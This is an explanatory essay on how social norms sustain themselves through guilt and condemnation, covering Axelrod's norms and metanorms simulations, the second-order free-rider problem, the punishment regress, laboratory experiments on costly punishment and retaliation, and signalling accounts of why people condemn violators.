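# Social norms as self-enforcing equilibria: how condemnation sustains norms and how norms collapse

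## What does it mean for a norm to enforce itself?

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow at least partly because violations meet disapproval, their own or that of others. Waiting one's turn in a queue and keeping a promise to a friend are both norms. Some norms, such as the one against stealing, overlap with laws, but many do not, and sociologists, economists, philosophers and legal scholars have long asked what sustains them. One influential answer comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. In this account, a norm lasts when each person does better by following it than by breaking it, given how everyone else behaves. Theorists call such a norm self-enforcing because people uphold it without an outside enforcer.

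Suppose a politician mocks an opponent's husband. Sarcasm about the opponent would have passed without comment, but most people on both sides regard the family as off-limits. Members of either party may rebuke the remark, or nobody may say anything. The economics paper *Whataboutism* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026) begins with a case of this kind. Its title refers to answering criticism by citing similar misconduct that the critic's own side left uncriticized. The paper notes that a rebuke carries more weight when it comes from the offender's own camp, and that a colleague who keeps quiet may be criticized for the silence. In what follows, condemnation means openly expressed disapproval of a violation or of someone's silence about one. The politician can foresee these reactions and weighs them against the applause or airtime the joke brings.

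### Conventions, norms and equilibria

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no one can gain by being the only one to change. The simplest examples involve no conflict of interest. Suppose two people want to have dinner together and don't care whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't, so meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on such cases in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises a convention, on his account, as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is the standard example. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

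Norms usually require something harder. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), illustrates the difference with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of this game. Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation, where people accept one, changes the game, because those who expect others to cooperate, and believe that others expect it of them, come to prefer cooperating. The new game has two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect.

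McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, instead distinguish norms from conventions by people's attitudes. They call a regularity of behaviour a norm if people support it at least partly because they think it is right, and a convention otherwise. A convention can easily become a norm. Once everybody drives on the right, people come to think of someone who drives on the left as immoral as well as foolish.

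Writers on norms use "self-enforcing" in two senses. Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, apply it to rules like the rule of the road, where violators are harmed without anyone deciding to punish them. An entry by the economist Peyton Young for the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* separates such rules, which are self-enforcing "at a primary level", from rules whose violation triggers sanctions, as when people express outrage at someone who jumps a queue. The norm against mocking an opponent's family is like the norm against queue-jumping. The insult doesn't automatically harm the person who makes it, so if the norm enforces itself, it does so through how other people choose to respond.

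### What a violator stands to lose

Posner and Rasmusen list six sanctions and illustrate them all with one example, in which a drunk driver hits a bus and kills a child. The driver has wrecked a car, which is an automatic sanction because the act carries its own penalty. The second sanction is the driver's guilt, and the third is shame, because the neighbours now look down on the driver. An employer learns that the driver is an alcoholic, which is an informational sanction because the act has revealed something the driver would rather have hidden. The child's parents condemn the driver, which is a bilateral costly sanction because particular people specified by the norm punish the driver at some cost to themselves. Finally, the whole community shuns the driver, which is a multilateral costly sanction.

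Models of norms need to distinguish only three kinds of these losses. An automatic penalty makes the violation less attractive in the first place. Guilt is the loss a violator feels even when nobody else reacts. Social sanction is any loss that other people impose, from a rebuke to exclusion. Shame falls awkwardly between guilt and social sanction. McAdams and Rasmusen describe a person who breaks no personal principle, and whom nobody has seen, but who suffers on learning that a friend strongly disapproves of such acts.

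A capacity for guilt can benefit the person who has it, as Posner and Rasmusen show with a small game. Parents decide whether to instil a conscience in their daughter. Later an employer, who can tell whether they did, decides whether to hire her. The job is worth 40 to her and her work is worth 50 to the employer, but she could steal 30 with no chance of being caught. If stealing would cause her less than 30 worth of guilt, she would steal, so the employer, foreseeing a loss of 20, does not hire her. If it would cause her more than 30, she would stay honest, so the employer hires her and she gets the 40 without ever feeling the guilt.

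Guilt also sustains norms where social sanction cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that people often follow norms when they have almost no chance of being caught, which a theory based only on fear of punishment has trouble explaining.

### A running example

Let t be the temptation, meaning what a person gains by breaking the norm. Let h be guilt. Let x be the share of people who comply, a number between 0 and 1, and let s be the strength of sanctions, meaning how much a violator loses when everyone else upholds the norm. The person complies if

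t ≤ h + s·x.

Economists have used expressions of this form for decades. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) restates George Akerlof's model of social custom, in which breaking the norm brings a higher material payoff, minus a psychological loss for those who believe in the norm and a loss of reputation that grows with the share of people who believe in it. The paper also restates a later model by Raúl López-Pérez, in which the penalty grows with the share of people who follow the norm, which is how x works here.

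The response curve shows, for each share x of people complying now, what share would then choose to comply. It is drawn in a square, with the current share along the bottom from 0 to 1, the resulting share up the side, and a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Where the curve meets the diagonal, people's choices reproduce the current share, so the population is in equilibrium. Compliance grows where the curve is above the diagonal and shrinks where it is below. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same device to study riots, giving each person a threshold, which is the share of others who must join in before that person does.

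Take t = 1, h = 0.3 and s = 1 for everybody. A violator gains 1 and loses 0.3 + x.

- If everyone complies, breaking the norm costs 1.3 and brings 1. Nobody does it, so full compliance is an equilibrium.
- If nobody complies, breaking the norm costs only 0.3. Everybody does it, and total violation is an equilibrium too.
- The two sides balance where 0.3 + x = 1, at x = 0.7. The general expression is (t − h)/s.

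The response curve therefore lies flat along the bottom of the square up to 0.7, the tipping point, then jumps to the top and stays there. A population that starts with 75 per cent compliance moves to 100 per cent, and one that starts with 65 per cent moves to zero. A population with exactly 70 per cent compliance would in principle stay there, since everyone is indifferent, but even the smallest change in compliance would move it to zero or 100 per cent.

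People in the compliant and lawless societies have the same temptations and consciences, and those in the lawless society would condemn violations just as harshly if the norm were in force. The two groups differ only in what the others around them are doing. The example does not explain how a population came to be above or below 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges the same limitation in equilibrium accounts of norms generally.

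The same numbers turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into the two-equilibrium game that Bicchieri describes. The temptation there was exactly 1. With a single partner, x is 1 if the partner cooperates and 0 if not, and the first player's payoffs become:

| First player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, with no norm | 4 | 1 |
| Defect, with guilt of 0.3 and a sanction of 1 from a cooperating partner | 2.7 | 0.7 |

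Without the norm, defecting is better in both columns. With it, cooperating is better against a cooperator (3 versus 2.7), and defecting is still better against a defector (0.7 versus 0). Bicchieri ranks the outcomes slightly differently, assuming that a norm follower prefers mutual defection to exploiting a cooperator, but her ranking gives the same two equilibria.

Real people differ in how strongly they are tempted. Suppose that 10 per cent of them feel a temptation of only 0.2, so that guilt alone makes them comply, and another 10 per cent feel a temptation of 1.5, which no sanction in the example can outweigh. The response curve now starts at 0.1 and jumps to 0.9 at x = 0.7, so the equilibria are 10 and 90 per cent compliance and the tipping point is unchanged. When temptations vary smoothly, the jump becomes a slope and the curve is S-shaped. For thresholds that cluster around a middling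 value with little spread, Gavrilets and colleagues report a stable equilibrium near each end and an unstable one in between. A norm can thus survive a certain number of violators, but only if s is large enough. In the basic example, full compliance stops being an equilibrium once s falls below 0.7.

The example holds guilt fixed at 0.3 however many people break the norm, but Bicchieri gives a reason to doubt that guilt works this way. A person surrounded by liars would probably think it illegitimate for others to expect the truth from them, and so feel no guilt about lying. If guilt shrinks in proportion to compliance, so that h = 0.3x, then people comply only if 1 ≤ 1.3x, and the tipping point rises from 0.70 to about 0.77. Full compliance and universal violation are both still equilibria, but full compliance now collapses if more than about 23% of people break the norm, rather than 30%.

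### Behaviour or belief?

In the example, x counts the people who comply. Philosophers disagree about whether compliance is what makes something a norm, which affects what x should count.

Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, defines a norm as a self-enforcing pattern of behaviour that people all follow, count on one another to follow, and prefer to follow as long as they think the others will. Some legal scholars go further and use "norm" to mean only equilibrium behaviour. McAdams and Rasmusen object because norms would then not be a subject distinct from game theory.

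Bicchieri also regards a norm that people follow as an equilibrium, but defines the norm by people's expectations and preferences. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it and may sanction them for breaking it (a normative expectation). By this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They would have had no reason to avoid such debts without a norm of reciprocity.

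Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood move the definition of a norm further from behaviour in their 2013 book *Explaining Norms*. They hold that a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of its members have matching normative attitudes, such as the belief that one ought to act on it, and a significant proportion know this. They support this definition with counterexamples. Henderson (2014), in a review of the book, recounts the case of Imelda's Inn, where a group of friends meet for lunch at a regular place and hour but would hate to think that anyone was obliged to come, so they have a practice but no norm. In another thought experiment, nearly all Moldovans think it wrong to urinate in public swimming pools, but nearly all of them do it, guiltily and in secret, so they have a norm but no practice of following it.

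In *Norms and Conventions*, Southwood and Eriksson (2011) warn against treating norms and conventions as the same thing. They argue that conventions mainly help people coordinate, whereas norms mainly make people accountable to one another.

Gaus (2014), also reviewing *Explaining Norms*, is not persuaded by the method. He argues that an explanatory model need not match every use of the English word "norm", and that Bicchieri's has produced surprising hypotheses that experiments have supported. He considers it a minor flaw if the model misses a case in which an entire people is wrong about what their neighbours do in the pool. Henderson is more sympathetic to putting normative attitudes at the centre, but doubts that anyone could hold them without also having some of the conditional preferences Bicchieri describes.

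Gaus seems right about the method, but when applied to the Moldovans, the formula implies different remedies depending on what x counts. Their temptation exceeds their guilt, and nobody sanctions them because they act in secret, so they violate the norm. If x counts compliers, it is zero and the norm is not in force. If x counts people who disapprove of violations, as it does in Akerlof's model, it is close to 1, and making violations visible, for example with a glass-walled pool, might be enough to bring the norm into force.

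Neither reading settles who does the sanctioning. In the formula, the loss s·x just happens to the violator. Some of it may well happen without anyone acting, since people suffer from believing that others think badly of them. Posner and Rasmusen describe a professor, arrested for patronizing a prostitute, who is humiliated by colleagues' silence alone. But someone has to decide to deliver a rebuke on television, which often leaves that person worse off, and taxes don't pay for it. Suppose that in the basic example only half of those who comply ever condemn violators. A violator in a fully compliant population then loses 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is less than the temptation of 1, so full compliance is no longer an equilibrium, even though everyone obeys the norm to begin with. Full compliance remains an equilibrium only if at least 70 per cent of people are willing to condemn violators, and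 they will go on doing so only if condemning is also the better choice for them.

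## Why would anyone pay to condemn a violator?

Condemning a violator is a burden on the person who does it, but it benefits everyone who wants the norm to last. When a politician mocks an opponent's husband, a party colleague who objects may lose a friend or a favour, while colleagues who keep quiet enjoy the same civil politics without that risk. If everyone leaves the objecting to somebody else, a norm that depends on condemnation fails. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Unlike ordinary free riders, who break the norm while others keep it, second-order free riders keep the norm but leave the punishing to others.

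Suppose that in a group of 20 people, a violator gains 3 from a violation and each of the other 19 people loses 1. Rebuking a violator prevents one later violation, but the rebuker loses 2 by doing it. The rebuke saves the 19 people a total of 19, while the rebuker loses 2 and the would-be violator misses out on 3, so the group comes out 14 ahead. But the rebuker's own share of the savings is only 1, which is less than the 2 they lost, so they would have done better to stay quiet.

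For biologists, the puzzle is how a readiness to punish could have evolved. Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, points out that such punishment benefits people who never punish and puts those who do at a disadvantage. Over time the non-punishers should leave more descendants or attract more imitators, until nobody punishes.

### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem on a computer in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt the program from his description in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005) and ran it for far longer than the computers of 1986 allowed.

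The payoffs are the same as in the example above. Each of 20 simulated players, or agents, gets one chance per round to defect. A defector gains 3, and every other agent loses 1. Before deciding, the agent learns how likely each of the others is to see a defection, a probability the program draws at random between 0 and 1. An agent who sees a defection may punish it, losing 2 to make the defector lose 9.

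An agent's strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness, each a multiple of one seventh from 0 to 1. The agent defects whenever its boldness exceeds the chance that others will see, and punishes each defection it sees with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The program assigns both numbers at random at the start.

After four rounds the program adds up the payoffs and creates a new generation. Agents whose total is at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Axelrod held the population at 20 but did not specify how, so Galan and Izquierdo removed or duplicated agents at random. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when an agent is copied, so new strategies keep appearing. Strategies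 that earn more than the others become more common, without any agent reasoning about the norm.

Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each, and got three different outcomes. He still concluded that populations would spend most of their time with high boldness and low vengefulness, which means that the norm has collapsed. The payoffs support this conclusion. In a population where everyone always defects, a fully vengeful agent sees about half of the 19 defections by others in each round and loses about 19 points punishing them, more than six times what it gains by defecting itself. A forgiving agent avoids this loss, so vengefulness declines, which makes boldness safer.

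Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this conclusion. They showed mathematically that in a simplified version of the game, where the traits can take any value from 0 to 1, the only state that can resist invasion by a single agent with a different strategy is one where everyone always defects and nobody ever punishes. When they ran the original game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, the norm almost always collapsed.

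### Punishing those who stay silent

Axelrod's remedy was to add a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. In the metanorms game, agents can also punish those who see a defection and let it pass. Each of the 18 agents other than the defector and the silent witness has the same chance of noticing the silence as of noticing the defection. Punishing silence, like punishing defection, lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the target's by 9. Axelrod also assumed that each agent is as vengeful toward silent witnesses as toward defectors.

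A witness who says nothing still saves 2, but now risks punishment. If all 18 others are fully vengeful, the expected loss is 162 times the chance that each of them notices, or 81 if that chance is one half. Silence is the better choice only when the chance is below 2/162, or about 1.2 per cent. The population established the norm in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

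This conclusion did not hold in longer runs. Galan and Izquierdo also found the norm in force almost every time after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed later. Favourable starting conditions don't help in the long run either. Mutation can turn any population into any other, so the eventual share of time a population spends in each state doesn't depend on where it started. *Axelrod's metanorms models* adds that without mutation, a population in which everyone had the same strategy would stay that way forever, so starting conditions would matter.

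Galan and Izquierdo also changed Axelrod's assumptions one at a time:

| Version of the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's own values | In force after 100 generations in almost all runs, but usually collapsed later |
| Mutation rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent | Collapsed much sooner, and the collapse was more lasting |
| Punishing silence costs 0.2 and takes 0.9, instead of 2 and 9 | Collapsed quickly and stayed collapsed |
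| Temptation to defect of 10 instead of 3 | Held in almost all runs |
| Copies go to the better-paid of two agents drawn at random | Collapsed quickly, and almost always in the long run |

A short calculation explains the counterintuitive result for temptation. An evolutionary model rewards agents for doing better than the others, and a defector who gains 3 and takes 1 from everyone else comes out 4 ahead. If all the others see and punish the defection, the defector loses 171 and each punisher loses 2, a relative loss of 169 for the defector. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being seen is below 4/169, about 2.4 per cent. About half of the worthwhile defections happen when that chance is below 1.2 per cent, where a silent witness gains too, so forgiving agents can spread. With a temptation of 10, the limit rises to 11/169, about 6.5 per cent. Four-fifths of the defections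 are then visible enough that witnesses who stay silent lose on average, and agents stay vengeful.

The same calculation shows how much the original result depended on harsh penalties for silence. In Axelrod's version, an agent could in principle lose 3,078 in a single round for staying silent, against 171 for defecting. When each of the penalties for silence is a tenth as large, an agent does better by staying silent whenever the chance of being seen is below about 12 per cent, which covers every defection worth committing. Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller penalties more realistic. They cite Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi, who observed that people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting but seldom grumble at colleagues for not complaining about it.

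Galan and Izquierdo point out that the model doesn't specify how much real time a generation represents. This is their reply to the possible objection that a norm only needs to survive the first few hundred generations, since no society stays the same for a million. Their objection about penalties doesn't depend on the time scale, because the norm collapses quickly with the milder penalties.

### The regress and how to stop it

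The metanorms game also depends on using a single trait for both kinds of punishment, so an agent can't condemn violators while ignoring those who keep silent. People can, and they have a reason to, because condemning silence also burdens whoever does it while benefiting everyone, so each person would rather leave it to others. A penalty for failing to condemn silence would solve the problem only if somebody were willing to impose it, and the same difficulty arises at every further level of punishment. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last in their model if agents could separate the two kinds of punishment.

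In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) criticize three ways of escaping this regress. Some theorists assume that a state does the punishing, which leaves unexplained how people enforced norms before there were states. Others assume that punishers give up nothing by punishing, but the problem returns if they give up even a little. A third group lets the regress continue forever, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson did in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992).

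*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two models by Boyd and Richerson. In one, punishment makes a free rider cooperate afterwards. A rare punisher can then come out ahead, because the extra cooperation can benefit the punisher more than punishing harms them. But once punishers are common, people who cooperate without punishing do better still, and as they multiply, free riding becomes attractive again. The population settles into a mixture of all three types. In the other model, punishers also punish cooperators who fail to punish. A single rule can then cover every level of the regress: punish anyone who breaks this rule, including by failing to punish. Where nearly everyone follows it, anyone who breaks it at any level is punished, and no one gains by being the only one to stop.

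This rule gives people a motive to punish violators, but it works equally well whatever behaviour it protects, as the title of the 1992 paper indicates. It could therefore sustain a harmful or pointless custom as easily as cooperation. Henrich and Boyd also doubt that people really punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on indefinitely. They call the infinite version logically sound but compare it to a mathematical trick.

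Their own solution requires only a finite ladder and a slight tendency to copy the majority. In their model, people choose what to do by imitating others, and give some weight to how successful a behaviour is and some weight, a, to how common it is. Let p be the share of people who have a trait such as punishing defectors. After each round, p changes by

p(1 − p) × [(1 − a)·D + a·(2p − 1)].

D is the payoff advantage of the trait, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and is negative if the trait lowers a person's payoff. The term 2p − 1 is positive when more than half the people have the trait, so conformity favours whatever the majority does.

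Conformity can't easily sustain cooperation without punishment. A cooperator bears the full cost of cooperating every time, which gives D its lowest value of −1. Cooperation then declines, even when nearly everyone cooperates, unless a, the strength of conformity, is above one half. Henrich and Boyd think conformity that strong is implausible, because a society with it could never adopt a new practice, however useful.

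Punishing is much cheaper when nearly everyone cooperates, because the only defections are then accidents, such as a friend who means to help with a move but has car trouble. Let e be the chance of such a lapse, N the size of the group, k the cost of punishing and d the loss to the person punished. When there are i levels of punishment, the weight on conformity that keeps the top level going is approximately

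a ≈ (k/d) × e × (N·e)^(i − 1).

In a group of 20 where people lapse 1 per cent of the time and punishment lowers its target's payoff by three times as much as the punisher's, conformity needs a strength of only about 0.0033 to sustain a single level of punishment. A second level, which punishes people who fail to punish, is needed only when someone defects by accident and someone else then fails by accident to punish, so it requires a fifth as much conformity, about 0.0007. A third level requires about 0.00013. If the group size multiplied by the lapse rate is less than 1, any amount of conformity is enough for some finite number of levels. Once people reliably punish at the top level, people at the level below are better off punishing, since those who don't get punished, and the same then holds for each lower level and for cooperation.

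With these numbers a society wouldn't need a ladder, because a weight of one third of one per cent on conformity would be enough to sustain plain punishment of defectors. The threshold is this low partly because the model scales the cost of punishing against the largest loss anyone could suffer, which is roughly what a person loses when the whole group punishes them. If imitators were more sensitive to small differences in payoff than the model assumes, sustaining punishment would take more conformity.

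Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that conformity stabilizes whatever behavior is common, so a population in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also in a stable equilibrium. Their model explains why condemnation persists once it is widespread. To explain how it becomes widespread, they need a separate argument about successful groups spreading their customs.

People who have internalized a norm can also stop the regress. They condemn violations whatever others do, because keeping quiet would make them feel guilty. In the running example, a violator gains 1 and loses 0.3 in guilt plus the share of people who condemn. Suppose that condemning lowers a person's payoff by 0.1 and that 30 per cent of people would feel guilty enough about silence to condemn anyway. If everyone else keeps quiet, a violator loses only 0.6, and the norm fails.

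Suppose the committed 30 per cent also condemn silence, and a silent bystander loses 0.4 when everybody condemns silence and proportionally less when fewer people do. The other 70 per cent would each lose 0.12 by keeping quiet and only 0.1 by speaking, so they speak. A violator now loses 1.3, and full compliance is an equilibrium. The regress stops because the committed minority condemns silence without the threat of a further penalty. But the minority has to be large enough. At 20 per cent, the others would lose only 0.08 by keeping quiet, so they would not speak.

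Henrich and Boyd suggest one way such a disposition could have evolved. In a group where most people already punish, someone who lapses less often is punished much less. Natural selection then favours genes that make people cooperate and punish more reliably, provided that the punishment they avoid outweighs the extra cost of cooperating. In the group of 20, with a single level of punishment and d = 3, this holds as long as the cost of cooperating is below 120. The argument resembles the game in which parents instil a conscience so that their daughter can get a job, except that here the other members of the group provide the incentive.

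Some researchers instead model punishment as less of a burden on the punisher. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, note that people in earlier models punished alone, regardless of what others did, so punishers lost so much when they were rare that they disappeared. Real people often punish a free rider together, and do so when it is worthwhile. Krasnow and colleagues return to the idea that punishment recruits cooperators. In their simulations, agents punish only some of the time, move between groups and cooperate in the presence of anyone who has punished them before. Punishment and cooperation both evolved, even in fairly large groups, without any competition between groups. If they are right, condemners can gain enough from condemning to make the second-order problem much smaller than it looks.

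### Do people pay to punish?

Experimenters have studied the question with public-goods games. Discover magazine describes one that the economist Benedikt Herrmann ran with colleagues. Each of four players begins a round with 20 tokens and may put any number of them into a common pot, which pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends up with 44, and if nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor 0.6 tokens, though the group as a whole gains.

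Players began by contributing an average of 8 to 14 tokens, depending on the group. They cut back as they noticed others giving less, and by the end they were contributing about 5 on average. Herrmann then repeated the game but let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had already made this comparison famous. In one of their experiments, the groups changed after every round so that no two players met twice. If punishing a free rider improved that person's later behaviour, only strangers benefited. This made the game a nearly pure case of the second-order problem, since a selfish player would never punish and free riders who expected this would ignore the threat. Many players punished anyway, mostly targeting those who had given less than the others, and contributions rose instead of falling.

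Free riders in these games cost the punisher money, so punishment might just be revenge. Fehr and the economist Urs Fischbacher tested this with a game in which one player divided money with a passive recipient, and an onlooker who had lost nothing could spend their own money to reduce the divider's. Most onlookers paid to punish dividers who kept more than half, and they paid more the less the recipient got. So people will condemn on behalf of strangers, though victims punished more heavily when they had the same power.

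These results show that many people punish when it costs a little money and nobody can find out who they are, but not that such punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments. He finds little support for the claim that it does so in the field, either in ethnographers' accounts of societies without central authority or in the history of institutions that communities have built to manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. People who design their own institutions, Guala argues, usually look for sanctions that place little burden on the people who impose them.

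The running example fits both sides. The committed minority who paid 0.1 to condemn would behave like the punishers in the laboratory. If condemning cost them 1 instead, many might keep quiet, and an observer would see little costly punishment.

### When the violator hits back

Condemning a violator can hurt the condemner, most obviously through retaliation. A free rider in the standard experiment can't respond to a particular punisher, but a politician can respond to a critic and usually does. In the running example, mild retaliation is enough to undo the norm. The undecided 70 per cent speak up because they lose 0.12 by staying silent and 0.1 by speaking. If retaliation raises the loss from speaking by 0.05, to 0.15, they fall silent. Even if the committed 30 per cent keep condemning, a violator then loses only 0.6, which is less than the temptation of 1. The norm collapses even though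 everyone still holds the same view of the violation.

In 2008 the economist Nikos Nikiforakis tested the effect of retaliation by adding a stage to the public-goods game in which punished players could punish back. Some did, partly for revenge and partly, it seems, to discourage further punishment. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. The groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish, because they had paid to punish without gaining cooperation.

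Bryson, Mitchell and Powers point out in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that people sometimes punish those who contribute to the common good. If generous players are also the most likely to punish, some of this may be retaliation against a suspected punisher or a pre-emptive warning. Whatever the motive, it further reduces the payoff from upholding the norm.

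Sometimes a whole community condemns people who condemn violators. Colombians call an informer a *sapo* (toad), and "no sea sapo" (don't be a toad) is a common way to tell someone to mind their own business. A student who reports a classmate for cheating, or a neighbour who objects to somebody jumping a queue, may hear it from people who also disapprove of cheating and queue-jumping. This reverses Axelrod's metanorm, under which agents punish those who stay silent about a violation.

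A norm against informing can enforce itself just as a norm of cooperation can. Suppose that someone who speaks up loses 0.1 for the trouble and another 0.5 if everybody mocks them, while a silent bystander loses nothing. Only people with strong convictions would speak up, and anyone who mocked an informer would be joined by everyone else. This is the "anything else" in the title of Boyd and Richerson's paper. Their rule for sustaining punishment can support condemning the people who report cheats as well as condemning the cheats themselves.

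## What does the person who condemns gain?

In most of the models so far, condemning is a burden that people take on because of conscience or the threat of punishment, but it can also benefit them. In the running example, mild retaliation undid the norm because the undecided 70 per cent lost 0.15 by speaking and only 0.12 by staying silent. If speaking also raises their standing by an amount worth 0.05, their net loss from speaking falls to 0.10. The undecided then speak, and a violator again loses 1.3, which is more than the temptation of 1. If speaking raises their standing by more than 0.15, people will condemn violators even where nobody punishes silence, so the regress never starts.

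### Condemning to look trustworthy

Suppose Dan criticizes his colleague Ted for going on Facebook at work. Charlotte, who works with both of them, may conclude that Dan wouldn't slack off himself, and so trust him with an important project. The psychologist Jillian Jordan gives this example in Live Science's *The Evolution of Moral Outrage*. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) sets out the theory behind it as a game.

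A player called the Signaller decides whether to punish someone for being selfish towards a third person. Another player, the Chooser, sees that decision and then decides whether to take the Signaller as a partner. Trustworthy Signallers do best by cooperating with a partner who trusts them, while exploitative ones do best by cheating. The Chooser wants a trustworthy partner but can't see which type a Signaller is.

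Punishing sometimes causes a Signaller a small loss and sometimes a large one, and winning a partner makes up for only the small loss. The theory depends on the premise that trustworthy people face the small loss more often. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons. First, punishing deters selfishness, so victims or leaders may reward it, and the circumstances that make it beneficial for someone to be trustworthy also make those rewards larger. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them against retaliation or join in the punishing.

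Suppose that half of all Signallers are trustworthy, and that a Chooser gains 1 from a trustworthy partner and loses 2 to an exploitative one. Accepting a random Signaller loses a Chooser 0.5 on average, so without further information Choosers accept nobody. Now suppose that punishing is easy for trustworthy people 60 per cent of the time and for exploitative people 20 per cent of the time, and that people punish exactly when it is easy. Of every 100 Signallers, 30 trustworthy and 10 exploitative ones punish. Three-quarters of punishers are therefore trustworthy, and a Chooser gains 0.25 on average by accepting one. Only a third of non-punishers are trustworthy, and accepting one loses the Chooser 1 on average. Choosers therefore accept only punishers, which gives people a reason to punish whenever it is easy.

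The signal fails if the two types are too alike. If exploitative people found punishing easy 40 per cent of the time, only 60 per cent of punishers would be trustworthy, and a Chooser would lose 0.2 on average by accepting a punisher. With these gains and losses, trustworthy people must find punishing easy more than twice as often as exploitative people do.

A clearer signal can also make punishing pointless. Suppose Signallers can also help somebody, and trustworthy people find helping easy 90 per cent of the time and exploitative people 10 per cent, however hard they find punishing. Someone who punishes but doesn't help has only a 25 per cent chance of being trustworthy, so Choosers look only at helping and nobody gains by punishing.

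Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions online with about 1,200 pairs of participants, each made up of a Signaller and a Chooser. Some Signallers could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money, some could share money with a stranger, and some could do both. The Chooser then decided how much money to send the Signaller, depending on what the Signaller had done. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the Signaller decided how much to return.

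| | Punishing, when it was the only option | Punishing, when helping was possible too | Helping, when it was the only option | Helping, when punishing was possible too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who did it | 41% | 30% | 81% | 82% |
| Extra money Choosers sent them, in percentage points | 16 | 4 | 39 | 37 |
| Extra money they returned, in percentage points | 8 | none | 25 | 22 |

In the experiments, people trusted punishers, and punishers proved trustworthy, but only when the punishers had no chance to help. The experiments did not vary how much punishing burdened different people, so they did not test the premise that it burdens trustworthy people less.

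Fear of punishers does not seem to explain why Choosers sent them more money, since a Signaller in this game had no way to retaliate. A second experiment gave further evidence against this explanation. Some Choosers played an ultimatum game, in which the Signaller could pay to reject a low offer, so it made sense to offer more to someone vengeful. These Choosers offered punishers only 3 percentage points more than non-punishers, compared with 16 points in the trust game.

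The experiments in which people paid to punish strangers anonymously are harder to reconcile with the theory, because anonymous punishment can't signal anything. Jordan and colleagues reply that outrage may move people to punish without any calculation, and that habits formed where others are watching may carry over to settings where nobody is. The reply is plausible, but it means that anonymous punishment can't count against the theory, so support for the theory has to come from comparisons such as the fall in the rate of punishing from 41 to 30 per cent.

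People who punish wrongdoers also compete for partners with people who help the victim. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021) reports 24 studies with 21,296 participants, in which observers preferred compensators to punishers as partners, even when the observers were inclined to punish. Condemnation probably benefits the condemner most when there is no kinder response that others would notice. For example, if a politician mocks an opponent's husband, a colleague could apologize to him privately, but voters would not know.

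### Why a cheap rebuke can be believable

A spoken rebuke is often a smaller sacrifice than the money these participants paid, so a dishonest person could easily copy it. Even so, *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) found that observers take verbal condemnation as a sign of good character, and that it convinces them more than a direct statement that the speaker behaves morally.

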